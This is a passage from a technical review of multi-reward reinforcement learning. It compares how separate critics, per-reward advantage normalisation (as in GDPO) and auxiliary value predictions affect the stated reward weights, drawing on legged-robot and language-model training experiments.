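where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of advantage k in the batch.

Several later projects use this formula or a close variant. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) applies it to a four-legged robot on a skateboard, with separate critics for pushing, gliding and behaviour that transfers to a real robot. *BeamDojo* (2025) trains a humanoid to walk on sparse footholds, with one critic for the foothold reward and another for ordinary walking. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (Elanjimattathil Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) trains a four-legged robot with an arm. It uses critics for walking, arm movement and the timing of foot contacts, and adds the normalised advantages without weights. In *TactileStep* (2026), a walking humanoid learns from a mixture of dense and sparse advantages.

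### How normalisation changes the weights

Normalising each advantage separately changes the utility. The formula above is the same as

A = Σ_k (w_k / σ_k) A_k − Σ_k w_k μ_k / σ_k.

The second sum is the same for every action in the batch, so it acts only as a baseline. In the first sum, component k has weight w_k/σ_k instead of w_k.

Suppose a walking robot has two reward components, progress and smoothness, each with a weight of 1. Their advantages both average zero, with standard deviations of 10 for progress and 0.1 for smoothness. The table shows an action that helps progress a lot but makes the movement slightly less smooth.

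| Component | Stated weight | σ | Effective weight | Advantage | Contribution as stated | Contribution after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | +5 | +5 | +0.5 |
| Smoothness | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Total | | | | | +4.8 | −1.5 |

The action is good under the stated utility, so PPO should make it more likely. But normalisation makes smoothness count 100 times as much relative to progress, so PPO makes the action less likely.

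The effective weights also change with the agent's behaviour during training, because PPO recalculates σ_k for every batch. If the robot's progress becomes more consistent and the σ for progress falls from 10 to 1, the weight of progress rises tenfold even though the designer's preferences haven't changed. Once the robot has nearly mastered a component, the remaining advantages are small, and dividing by a small σ magnifies them along with any noise. Some methods for training language models normalise in a similar way within groups of answers to the same prompt.

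Ordinary PPO divides by the standard deviation of the *total* advantage. This divides every component's weight by the same number, which changes the size of the update but not the balance between the components.

Normalising each component also makes the agent insensitive to the scale of its rewards. If a designer multiplies a reward by 10, its advantage and its σ both grow tenfold and the change cancels out. Elanjimattathil Vijayan and colleagues observed this when they multiplied all the walking rewards or all the arm rewards by 5 or 10. The robot trained with three critics behaved much as before, while the robot trained with one critic learned only the task with the larger rewards. The researchers present this as robustness to poorly tuned rewards. But a designer who decides that accurate arm movement is ten times as important, and scales its reward to match, would also get much the same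 robot as before.

The comparison in *RobotKeyframing* has a similar explanation. Zargarbashi and colleagues tuned the weights of the single-critic and multi-critic methods separately for targets 25 to 50 steps ahead, then kept those weights when training on targets 50 to 75 and 75 to 100 steps ahead. The multi-critic method learned about as fast as before, but the single-critic method took much longer to improve. Normalisation had in effect retuned only the multi-critic method, so the result doesn't show that separate value estimates were better.

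In *APEX*, Sood, Nakhwa and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to imitate recorded animal movements, with one critic for style and one for the task. The two-critic versions kept tracking the movements accurately when the velocity rewards were increased, while the single-critic versions got much worse. Adding a second critic to DeepMimic, an established imitation method, also consistently made it more stable and accurate. The paper gives no numbers for either comparison. The first comparison again tests robustness to a change in the weights.

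Practitioners can reply that the original weights were only rough guesses. They want a robot that reaches its target without falling over, and they judge it by success rates and tracking errors, not by its total reward. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend starting with equal weights on the normalised advantages and making small adjustments, which is easier than tuning raw rewards with very different scales. This defence is sensible, but it gives up the assumption that the utility is known. It also doesn't show that several critics are needed once good weights have been found. Researchers could test this by recording the effective weights in a multi-critic run and training a single critic on rewards with those weights.

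### Comparisons that keep the weights

Some projects use several critics without normalising each advantage separately, so their comparisons give more information about the effect of splitting the critic. Two of them, which share a first author, normalise only the weighted sum of the advantages. In *PUMA*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to cross stepping stones, and to clear gaps or climb onto platforms by kicking off sloping walls. Three critics evaluated speed tracking, foot placement and smooth movement. In *GUIDE*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a similar robot to reach a distant goal whose location it was given only once, at the start. One critic evaluated the sparse rewards and the other evaluated the dense ones.

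Both papers compare the full method with a version that has a single critic for the total reward. The table gives success rates in simulation. The first five rows are for the parkour robot, tested in 1,000 trials per task, and the last row is for the navigation robot, tested in ten runs of 1,000 episodes.

| Task | One critic | Several critics |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping stones | 96.8% | 98.7% |
| Gap, 60° wall | 90.9% | 98.6% |
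| Gap, 80° wall | 45.7% | 96.2% |
| Platform, 60° wall | 89.0% | 96.8% |
| Platform, 80° wall | 19.9% | 94.7% |
| Dense obstacles | 88.5% | 99.9% |

The parkour results also held on a real robot, tested in ten trials per task. On the 80° walls, the single-critic robot never succeeded, while the robot trained with three critics cleared the gap every time and reached the platform eight times. The single-critic robot had not learned to earn the foot-placement reward and pushed off the wall too weakly.

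These are the largest gains in any of the comparisons, and normalisation can't explain them. But the many test trials only measure how reliable a trained policy is, not how much results would vary between training runs. The parkour robot also had three critic networks instead of one, and therefore more capacity. Wang and colleagues report that its critics had a lower and steadier prediction error, but none of them predicted the same quantity as the single critic, so the errors aren't directly comparable.

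Tolomei, Mittal and colleagues (2026) provide a more complete comparison in *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL*. Their four-legged robot uses an arm to push boxes and move chairs without gripping them. One critic network has three heads for the task, exploration (bringing the arm close to a promising contact point) and smooth, safe movement. The actor learns from the weighted sum of the three advantages, without normalising each one separately. During training, the exploration weight falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the smoothness weight rises from 0.15 to 0.24.

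The researchers trained PPO with one head and with three, each with and without this schedule, using five random seeds. For the single head, they applied the schedule to the reward weights. On the chair task, with one head and fixed weights, the robot failed to make useful contact in 9.1% of trials, and the schedule reduced this to 4.0%. With three heads and fixed weights, the robot overcame the contact problem but tipped the chair over more often, because the exploration reward kept drawing its arm towards the contact point. With three heads and the schedule, it had the highest success rate, 94.1%, and tipped the chair over in 4.4% of trials.

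The schedule seems to account for most of the improvement in consistency. With fixed weights, the standard deviation of the success rate across seeds was 9.7 percentage points for one head and 4.2 for three. With the schedule, it was 1.2 and 0.98. Tolomei and colleagues say that conflicting objectives made the single head with the schedule unstable, but a spread of 1.2 points is weak evidence of that. The average time to move the chair was also almost identical, at 9.1 seconds for one head and 9.2 for three. Using three heads still raised the success rate, and extra capacity is unlikely to be the reason, since the heads shared nearly all of the network.

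### Resolving conflicts between components

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison. Its method, GCR-PPO, gives the critic one head per reward term and calculates a separate policy gradient for each term, which is the direction in which that term would change the actor's parameters. It divides all the advantages by the standard deviation of their sum, so this step preserves the stated weights.

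Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, meaning that a small step in favour of one term harms the other. GCR-PPO then removes the conflicting part of gradient g_i by projection:

g_i ← g_i − (g_i · g_j / ‖g_j‖²) g_j.

Munn and colleagues divide the reward terms into task terms, such as moving at the right speed, and regularisers, such as penalties for high motor forces. If a task term and a regulariser conflict, their method changes only the regulariser's gradient. If two terms of the same kind conflict, it changes both gradients.

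For example, suppose the policy has two parameters, the task gradient is (2, 0) and the regulariser's gradient is (−1, 1). Their inner product is −2, so the method changes the regulariser's gradient to (−1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 1). The total update becomes (2, 1) instead of (1, 1). The regulariser still changes the second parameter but no longer reduces the task's update to the first.

GCR-PPO's projection also departs from the known utility. Suppose a robot has reached the best balance of speed and energy use under the stated weights, so that the two gradients are equal and opposite. Ordinary PPO would stop there on average, but GCR-PPO removes the whole energy gradient and keeps increasing the speed. The projection can still help an agent escape a poor policy on the way to a good one. Munn and colleagues also measure success by the total reward, so their gains count under the original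 utility.

GCR-PPO scored an average of 4.6% higher than PPO on 13 tasks from the simulator IsaacLab, with ten seeds per method. Each percentage is the difference between the two scores divided by their average. GCR-PPO scored higher on ten tasks, significantly so on four, and significantly lower on one. On the Humanoid task, for instance, it earned a reward of 330, compared with 277 for PPO. The improvement tended to be larger on tasks with more conflicts between gradients.

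The researchers also built two sets of harder tasks, partly because the IsaacLab rewards were already heavily tuned for ordinary PPO. These tasks added style goals, such as a certain stride length or hip height, to humanoid running and throwing. GCR-PPO improved on PPO by 79.7% in running and 2.6% in throwing. Resolving the conflicts made training up to 54% slower.

An ablation kept the separate heads and advantages but did not modify the gradients. It performed 2.1% better than PPO on the IsaacLab tasks, beating it on 7 of 13, and 12.04% worse on the new tasks, for an overall gain of 0.21%. The ablation differs from PPO in more than its critic, because it applies PPO's limit on policy changes to each component separately. Suppose an action has component advantages of +2 and −1 and has already become more likely by the maximum amount. Ordinary PPO stops changing the action's probability,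 while the ablation only stops the +2 component from raising it, so the −1 component still lowers it.

Another version resolved conflicts without giving task terms priority. It did about as well as the full method on the IsaacLab tasks, with a gain of 4.8%, but scored 65% worse than PPO on throwing. The large gains on the new tasks therefore depended on distinguishing rewards that defined the task from those that only regulated movement, and the weighted sum doesn't contain that information.

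## Normalising each reward separately when training language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often do without a critic. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares their scores with each other. If the answers earn total rewards R_1, …, R_G, the advantage of answer j is

A_j = (R_j − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

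Suppose one of four answers is correct and earns 1 point, while the others earn nothing. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely.

Without a critic, the trainer learns no component values, so keeping the rewards separate can only change how it converts them into advantages. Subtracting each reward's own mean and then summing gives the same result as subtracting the mean of the total, so any difference must come from dividing by the standard deviation.

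### Reward collapse and GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) argued in *GDPO* that GRPO loses information when it adds up several rewards before normalising them. Their simplest case has two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, each worth 1 point. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although the better answer now satisfies both requirements instead of one. This loss of information, called *reward collapse*, leaves only two outcomes for the six possible pairs of totals (ignoring order): ±0.7071 if the totals differ, and zero if they are equal.

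Their remedy, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), standardises each reward within the group and then adds up the results. For totals of 0 and 1, only one reward varies, so the advantages are still ±0.7071. For totals of 0 and 2, both rewards vary and each contributes ±0.7071, which gives ±1.4142. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers.)

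A second step standardises the sums across the whole training batch, which contains many prompts. This stops the advantages from growing as designers add rewards. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, show that the batch mean is already zero, so this step only divides every advantage by the same number. An advantage of 1.4142 therefore stays twice as large as one of 0.7071. Without this step, GDPO sometimes failed to converge.

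If the rewards have weights, GDPO applies them after the first step. Each reward's effective weight is therefore its stated weight divided by its standard deviation, as with the legged robots. GDPO measures that standard deviation separately for each prompt.

### The original experiments

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. The first was tool calling, in which a model has to request the right function with the right inputs. One reward was either 0 or 1, depending on the format of the answer. The other ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the requests matched a reference. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, for 100 steps with four answers per prompt, and repeated each run five times.

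The mathematics experiments rewarded models separately for giving a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Three models trained for 500 steps with 16 answers per prompt. The table shows results for tool calling and for AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. In the table, the second requirement is the correct format for tool calling and the length limit for mathematics.

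| Test and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Second requirement met, GRPO | Second requirement met, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 23.1% | 29.4% | 89.2% | 93.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 50.2% | 53.1% | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 97.5% | 99.9% |

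Across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the 15 comparisons and less accurate in four. It exceeded the length limit less often in all 15. With the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

For code, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with rewards for passing tests and for keeping correct solutions short. On four benchmarks, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. When the researchers added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods passed about as many tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its answers broke the length limit less often.

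A control experiment used GRPO without dividing by the group's standard deviation, so the advantage was the total reward minus the group's mean. On tool calling, the smaller model received about as much correctness reward in training as with GDPO, but it never learned the format, averaging 0% correctly formatted answers over five runs.

### Where the lost information comes from

The two-answer example also works with a single reward. Whether that reward gives the answers 0 and 1 points or 0 and 2, GRPO produces advantages of ±0.7071, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the advantages are ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that dropping the division restores few distinctions when there are more answers or more rewards.

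Many of the remaining distinctions are between answers that earn different rewards but the same total. For three answers with r1 = (1,1,0) and r2 = (0,0,1), the standardised rewards cancel exactly, because each answer earns exactly one of the two rewards. Liu and colleagues use this example but mistakenly state that GDPO gives the answers non-zero advantages. Non-zero advantages for answers with equal totals require a third reward. The next table shows four answers that each earn exactly one of three rewards, and uses the population standard deviation.

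| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r1 standardised | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| r2 standardised | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| r3 standardised | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| Sum before the batch step | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | +0.15 |

Under the stated utility, all four answers are equally good, and GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. GDPO makes the first and last answers more likely, because fewer answers in the group earned the rewards that those two earned. If every group in the batch looked like this one, the batch step would scale the advantages up to ±1. GDPO has introduced a preference that the designer never stated, rather than recovering lost information about which answer is better.

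The effect is usually modest in small groups. Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, note that with four answers, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no reward is either 0.50 or 0.58 whenever the reward varies, so the weights change little. They expect larger distortions with continuous rewards. Larger groups also allow more distortion. With 16 answers, a reward that either one or 15 answers earn counts about twice as much as one that eight earn, so a nearly mastered skill can gain weight as well as a rare one.

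Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, prove that adding the weighted rewards and then normalising the sum preserves the stated weights within a group. If the rewards all have different spreads, normalising each one separately preserves the weights only when a single reward has all the weight.

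Across prompts, however, GRPO can distort the weights more than GDPO. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.1. On one prompt, all four answers are correct and two have the right format. On another, all four have the right format and two are correct. The better answers score 0.1 points higher on the first prompt and 1 point higher on the second, yet GRPO gives them an advantage of 1 in both cases. GDPO gives them 0.1 and 1 before the batch step, which matches the weights. A trainer could avoid both distortions by adding up the weighted rewards, subtracting each group's mean and dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch.

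### Better training or a different goal?

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already proposed separate normalisation, without the batch step, in *MO-GRPO*. They trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one automatic score for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more between answers, so it dominated the sum. In one example, a Llama model trained with GRPO stopped using Japanese and rephrased the English sentence. An AI judge preferred this model's translations to those of the untrained model 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with separate normalisation.

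But GRPO did better on the stated objective, the sum of the two scores. On the test set, its translations averaged 0.60 for accuracy and 0.90 for readability, a total of 1.50. Separate normalisation averaged 0.66 and 0.69, a total of 1.35. GRPO also had the higher total with the two other models tested on Japanese. GRPO's translations were worse because the sum was a poor measure of translation quality, and separate normalisation happened to change the weights in a helpful direction.

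The tool-calling results are stronger evidence for GDPO. Both rewards were higher than with GRPO, so their total was higher under any positive weights. The control without division kept the stated weights but matched GDPO only on correctness. Changing the weights during training can therefore help a model score better under the original ones. Similarly, temporarily reducing the penalty for falling helped MacGlashan and colleagues' simulated walker make early progress. The control was imperfect, though, because it lacked the batch step that GDPO sometimes needed to converge.

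### Captions and the proof in BalCapRL

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) applied GDPO to image-captioning models. It used three continuous rewards: precision (the share of a caption's statements that are correct and refer to something visible), recall (how much of a reference caption the generated caption covers) and language quality.

They prove that if the other answers in a group stay the same, GRPO's advantage for an answer depends only on its total reward. A precise but incomplete caption and a complete but careless one therefore get the same advantage if their totals are equal, whereas separate normalisation can give them different advantages. The proof is correct, but a weighted sum is meant to treat answers with equal totals as equally good. If the sum is the real goal, its weights already set the trade-off between precision and recall, and there is no reason to prefer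 either caption, so the sum must be wrong if one caption is actually better.

In the accompanying experiment, separate normalisation still performed much better than ordinary GRPO. With equal weights, the model scored 52.0 on a test of correctness and completeness after training with separate normalisation and 38.0 after training with GRPO, compared with 43.3 before training. Ye and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower score to its difficulty in learning from several rewards at once. But GRPO's captions were also less than half as long (96 compared with 203), so the model may instead have learned to avoid mistakes by writing less. Comparing the total training rewards would help show whether GRPO failed to maximise the sum of the rewards or the sum was badly chosen.

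### Weights that follow the stage of training

Models master some rewards earlier than others. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) argues that GDPO then magnifies the noise left in the mastered rewards, as separate normalisation can when training robots.

In one example, four answers all score well on a mastered reward, with random differences of ±0.05, and one of them makes real progress on a harder reward. After normalisation, the noise counts for ±1.41 and the progress for 1.73. If the answer that made progress was also 0.05 down on the mastered reward, its total is about 0.3. An answer that made no progress but was 0.05 up gets a higher total, about 0.8. GRPO can also go wrong if the progress is so small that the noise cancels it out before the division by the standard deviation.

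Stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW) gives each reward a weight proportional to its standard deviation divided by its mean, both calculated over the batch. For two yes-or-no rewards, one earned by 10% of answers and the other by 90%, these ratios are 3 and 0.33, so the harder reward gets 90% of the weight. A designer can multiply these weights by fixed priorities, but the balance between the rewards still shifts during training. Adding a constant to a reward also changes its weight, as He and colleagues acknowledge, even though it doesn't change which answer is best.

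SA-MRPO, the method in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, works similarly but reduces a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. In one mathematics experiment, strengthening this effect raised the average correctness reward from 0.533 to 0.540 but lowered the average length reward from 0.923 to 0.899, so their unweighted sum fell from 1.456 to 1.439. This may be a good trade for someone who cares mainly about correctness, but they could express that preference more clearly with a larger fixed weight.

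Automatic reweighting can turn a reward into a penalty. Olaleye and colleagues tested a method that corrects for overlap between rewards, so that an answer doesn't get credit twice for the same quality. When two rewards were almost identical and had weights of 1 and 0.3, the correction made the second weight negative. The model's average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

### Mixing policies instead of rewards

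Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that GDPO "remains a form of implicit reward weighting". They argue that conflicting rewards still compete within each update, so the model learns a compromise that satisfies none of them well.

Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and another that imitates answers that fail on any reward. All the policies share one language model and differ mainly in a short learned prefix. When the model writes an answer, PRISM combines the scores that the policies give to each possible next token:

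z = α_1 z_1 + … + α_N z_N − γ z_bad.

The α values set the importance of each reward, and γ is their sum minus 1. Users can change the α values after training, but the model has to process every token once for each policy.

PRISM doesn't optimise the original weighted sum either, because its underlying objective subtracts a penalty for answers that do badly on any single reward. The derivation combines the probabilities of complete answers, but the method combines scores one token at a time, which isn't generally equivalent. Being able to change the weights later is also less useful when the utility is known.

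On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a small DeepSeek model gave answers that were both correct and properly formatted 28.4% of the time when trained with PRISM, compared with 8.7% with GDPO. The gain was smaller for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 28.6% with PRISM and 26.8% with GDPO.

### Later comparisons of GRPO and GDPO

Other researchers also test GDPO in these papers. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison on programming with seven rewards. The scores in the table are percentages, except those for summaries, which an AI judge marked out of 20.

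| Source | Task and model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.55 | 33.82 |
| He and colleagues | Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | 36.27 | 35.58 |
| He and colleagues | Summaries, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.20 | 18.80 |
| Hu and colleagues | Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 25.96 | 25.95 |
| Hu and colleagues | Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 35.59 | 35.40 |
| Hu and colleagues | Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 43.29 | 43.41 |
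| Hu and colleagues | Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.28 | 48.88 |
| Liang and colleagues | GPQA, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 6.25 | 8.71 |
| Liang and colleagues | GPQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21.21 | 21.43 |
| Liang and colleagues | GPQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 27.46 | 26.79 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 33.2 | 42.6 |

GDPO is ahead in seven of the 11 comparisons, but most of the gaps are small. The exception is the mathematics test, whose results are averages over two or three training runs. GDPO's answers on that test were also shorter, at 487 tokens versus 834.

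CorrGRPO keeps the summed reward and changes only the divisor, which depends on how strongly the rewards are correlated rather than how widely they vary. It therefore preserves the stated weights within each group. It beat GDPO by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points at all four model sizes, but it doesn't prevent the collapse in Liu and colleagues' original example, since totals of (0,1) and (0,2) both lead to advantages of ±0.5. At least on these programming tasks, how the trainer scales the advantages seems to matter more than whether it normalises each reward separately.

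### Making an easy reward depend on a hard one

In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, models trained with either GRPO or GDPO earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. The length reward is easier to earn than the correctness reward. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 made little difference to how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit.

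They then *conditioned* the length reward on correctness, so that a short answer earned it only if it was also correct.

| Answer | Plain sum | With conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

Under the plain sum, a short wrong answer is worth as much as a long correct one. Conditioning the length reward on correctness removes this equivalence. This changes the utility, but the change is explicit in the reward formula and doesn't depend on the other answers in the group. Conditioning also doesn't require separate normalisation, because the designer can calculate the new reward for each answer and add it to the total before training.

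With conditioning, changes to the weight had a steadier effect. Varying the weight also partly tests whether GDPO's advantage comes only from how it weights the rewards. Averaged over five mathematics tests, GDPO with equal weights reached 70.4% accuracy and broke the length limit in 4.9% of answers. GRPO reached the same accuracy when the length reward had a weight of 0.5, but broke the limit in 17.1% of answers. GRPO didn't match GDPO on both measures at any of the four weights tested. But fixed weights can't reproduce how GDPO's weighting changes from prompt to prompt, and GRPO still divided by each group's spread, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

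*What Broke & Why* also recommends conditioning, so that secondary rewards count only when the answer is correct, instead of being normalised alongside correctness. The recommendation follows four attempts to use versions of GDPO for a language-model agent. None beat the existing method, which used a single reward. One run was unstable and another ran out of memory, so these failures are weak evidence against GDPO itself.

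## Predicting reward components as auxiliary tasks

In the methods described so far, what the agent learns about each reward component directly affects which actions it takes or reinforces. An agent can instead learn and act on one scalar value while its network also predicts the components. The agent doesn't use these predictions to choose actions. Training them changes the hidden layers they share with the policy and the scalar value, which is meant to help those layers extract more useful features. *Work in Progress* (2020) defines an *auxiliary task* as one whose only purpose is to help the network learn a good representation.

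The network minimises a combined loss,

L = L_main + Σ_i λ_i L_i,

where L_main is the loss of the ordinary agent and L_i is the error of extra prediction i. The λ values control how strongly each prediction shapes the shared layers and are unrelated to the weights in the utility. A designer can raise the λ for fuel tenfold without telling the agent to save more fuel.

### General value functions and Horde

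A component value is only one of the many predictions that an agent could learn. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, gave a formal definition that covers a much wider range. A general value function has four ingredients:

- a signal r(s), which the prediction adds up on arriving in each state;
- a policy π, which the prediction assumes the agent will follow;
- a continuation function γ(s), the probability that the prediction continues after reaching state s;
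- a final signal z(s), which the prediction adds once if it stops in s.

The value of taking action a in state s and then following π is

q(s,a) = E[ r(S_1) + r(S_2) + … + r(S_T) + z(S_T) ],

where S_1 is the next state and T is the step at which the prediction stops. The agent itself carries on after that step. With r = 1 and z = 0, for example, the function predicts how many steps remain until some event.

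If γ is the same in every state, each step counts γ times as much as the one before, as in ordinary discounting. A component value is therefore a general value function with one reward component as its signal, the agent's own policy, and a final signal of zero. Newer work, such as *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026), uses a single signal, the *cumulant*, and multiplies the γ values along the path. The two forms agree if the cumulant is r(s) + (1 − γ(s)) z(s).

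The Horde system learns many of these functions in parallel. Each learner, or "demon", has its own weights, but all use the same fixed features of the robot's sensor readings. The demons learn off-policy because they learn about many policies, while the robot can follow only one at a time.

Sutton and colleagues tested Horde on a wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, magnetic fields and nearby obstacles. One demon learned to predict how soon the robot would reach a wall if it kept driving forward. Another predicted how long the wheels would take to stop, and adjusted its predictions when the researchers moved the robot from carpet into the air and then onto a wooden floor. In a third experiment, the robot turned at random for 100,000 steps while eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading. All eight learned nearly optimal policies. Learning one policy while following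 it took about 25,000 steps, so learning all eight in parallel took half as long as learning them one at a time. In another experiment, after 8.5 hours of random driving, the robot could turn and drive straight towards a light.

In *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time*, Modayil, White and colleagues (2012) showed that a robot could learn and make thousands of accurate predictions ten times a second. The experiments established that extra predictions can take little compute, but not that these predictions help with a main task. Horde's features were fixed, so learning one prediction could not improve the features available to another.

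### UNREAL

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, let the predictions shape the features. Their agent, UNREAL, is A3C with three additions. Its network has convolutional layers that process the screen image, followed by a recurrent layer that remembers earlier images. The policy and the scalar value use both. The three auxiliary tasks are:

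- *Pixel control.* The agent divides the centre of the image into a 20 × 20 grid. For each of the 400 cells, it learns by Q-learning how to make the pixels change as much as possible. This task trains the convolutional and recurrent layers.
- *Reward prediction.* From three successive images, the network predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of the training examples have a non-zero reward, however rare rewards are in the game. This task trains only the convolutional layers.
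- *Value replay.* The agent trains its ordinary value estimate again on recent experience, using a memory of the last 2,000 steps.

Pixel control uses local bootstrapping, so an agent that chose actions by summing the cells' values could get stuck in an attractor, but UNREAL never sums them. UNREAL also doesn't choose actions with its reward predictions, so it can train them on deliberately unbalanced examples that would bias a value estimate. HRA and SAC-D have less freedom in how they train their heads because they use the sum of the heads to choose or improve actions.

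Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on Labyrinth, a set of 13 three-dimensional levels in which the agent gathers fruit, explores mazes or plays laser tag. In the best three runs from a search over training settings, UNREAL reached 87% of an expert human's score on average, compared with 54% for A3C. They describe this as more than double, but only the median more than doubled, from 45% to 92%. UNREAL also needed about a tenth as much experience to match A3C's best performance. On 57 Atari games, it had a mean score of 880% of the human level and a median of 250%. These were record results in 2016, but later agents such as MuZero and Agent57 far surpassed them.

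In ablations, each auxiliary task improved A3C's performance on Labyrinth, and combining all three worked best. On three maze levels, the researchers also compared pixel control with two simpler tasks, retuning the settings for each. Pixel control worked best, followed by predicting how the pixels would change next, then reconstructing the image. With reconstruction, the agent learned faster at first but ended up with lower scores than plain A3C. Jaderberg and colleagues suspect that the agent focused too much on irrelevant parts of the image, because rewarding objects are rarely in view.

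None of these tasks splits the reward into components. UNREAL's success shows that auxiliary predictions can be useful, but not whether predicting reward components would help.

### How extra predictions change the features

A small example shows what component predictions could add. Suppose a delivery robot can be in one of two states, and the episode ends after one reward. Both reward components have a weight of 1.

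| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery reward | 3 | 1 |
| Fuel reward | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

A network that predicts only the total can treat A and B as the same state without error. If the robot then discovers a way to save one unit of fuel that works only in A, the totals become 2 and 1, and the network has to start distinguishing the states. It would already have learned to do so if it had also been predicting the components.

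Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, generalize this argument. They consider a network that computes d features of each state and predicts every value as a weighted sum of them. One value function is easy to fit, since the network can use the function itself as a feature, but that feature may be useless once the policy changes. They therefore judge a set of features by how well it can represent the value functions of all policies.

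They also prove that the features with the smallest total squared error for a given set of predictions span the set's first d *principal components*. These are the directions that account for most of the predictions' size.

In the delivery example, two features are enough to represent both components and the total exactly. If the network has room for only one feature and all three predictions are weighted equally, the best feature is about 0.96 in A and 0.29 in B, because the components are much larger in A. With that feature, the network's best prediction of the total is 1.19 in A and 0.36 in B, although the correct value is 1 in both. If the network only had to predict the total, one feature would be enough to do so exactly. Auxiliary tasks that help a large network can therefore interfere with a small one.

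Reward components have an advantage over tasks such as pixel control. If the features can represent every component value under the agent's policy, they can also represent the ordinary value, which is a weighted sum of the component values. But there are usually few components. Nine components under a single policy give the network at most nine independent functions to represent, and these may not be the ones needed when the policy changes.

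Bellemare and colleagues trained networks with 16 features in a small grid of four connected rooms. The networks predicted the value of one random policy, the values of 1,000 deterministic policies chosen at random, or the values of 1,000 policies that each maximise the return from some states and minimise it from others. Predicting the single value function produced features that mostly recorded the distance to the goal, and agents using them failed to learn a good policy even when given more features. The 1,000 randomly chosen policies produced even worse features, because nearly all of them avoided the goal. The third set produced features that reflected the layout of the rooms and allowed agents to learn good policies. Making many predictions therefore does not guarantee useful features. Finding even one policy in the third set can be computationally intractable, which makes this approach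 impractical for large problems.

*On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) studies how features change during training. The update to each feature is proportional to the prediction error times that feature's output weight. When rewards are rare, the network can predict a value near zero everywhere by shrinking its output weights, and the features then almost stop learning. Even with many heads predicting the same value, the features can shrink towards zero if there is no reward. Predicting the future totals of randomly generated signals prevents this collapse.

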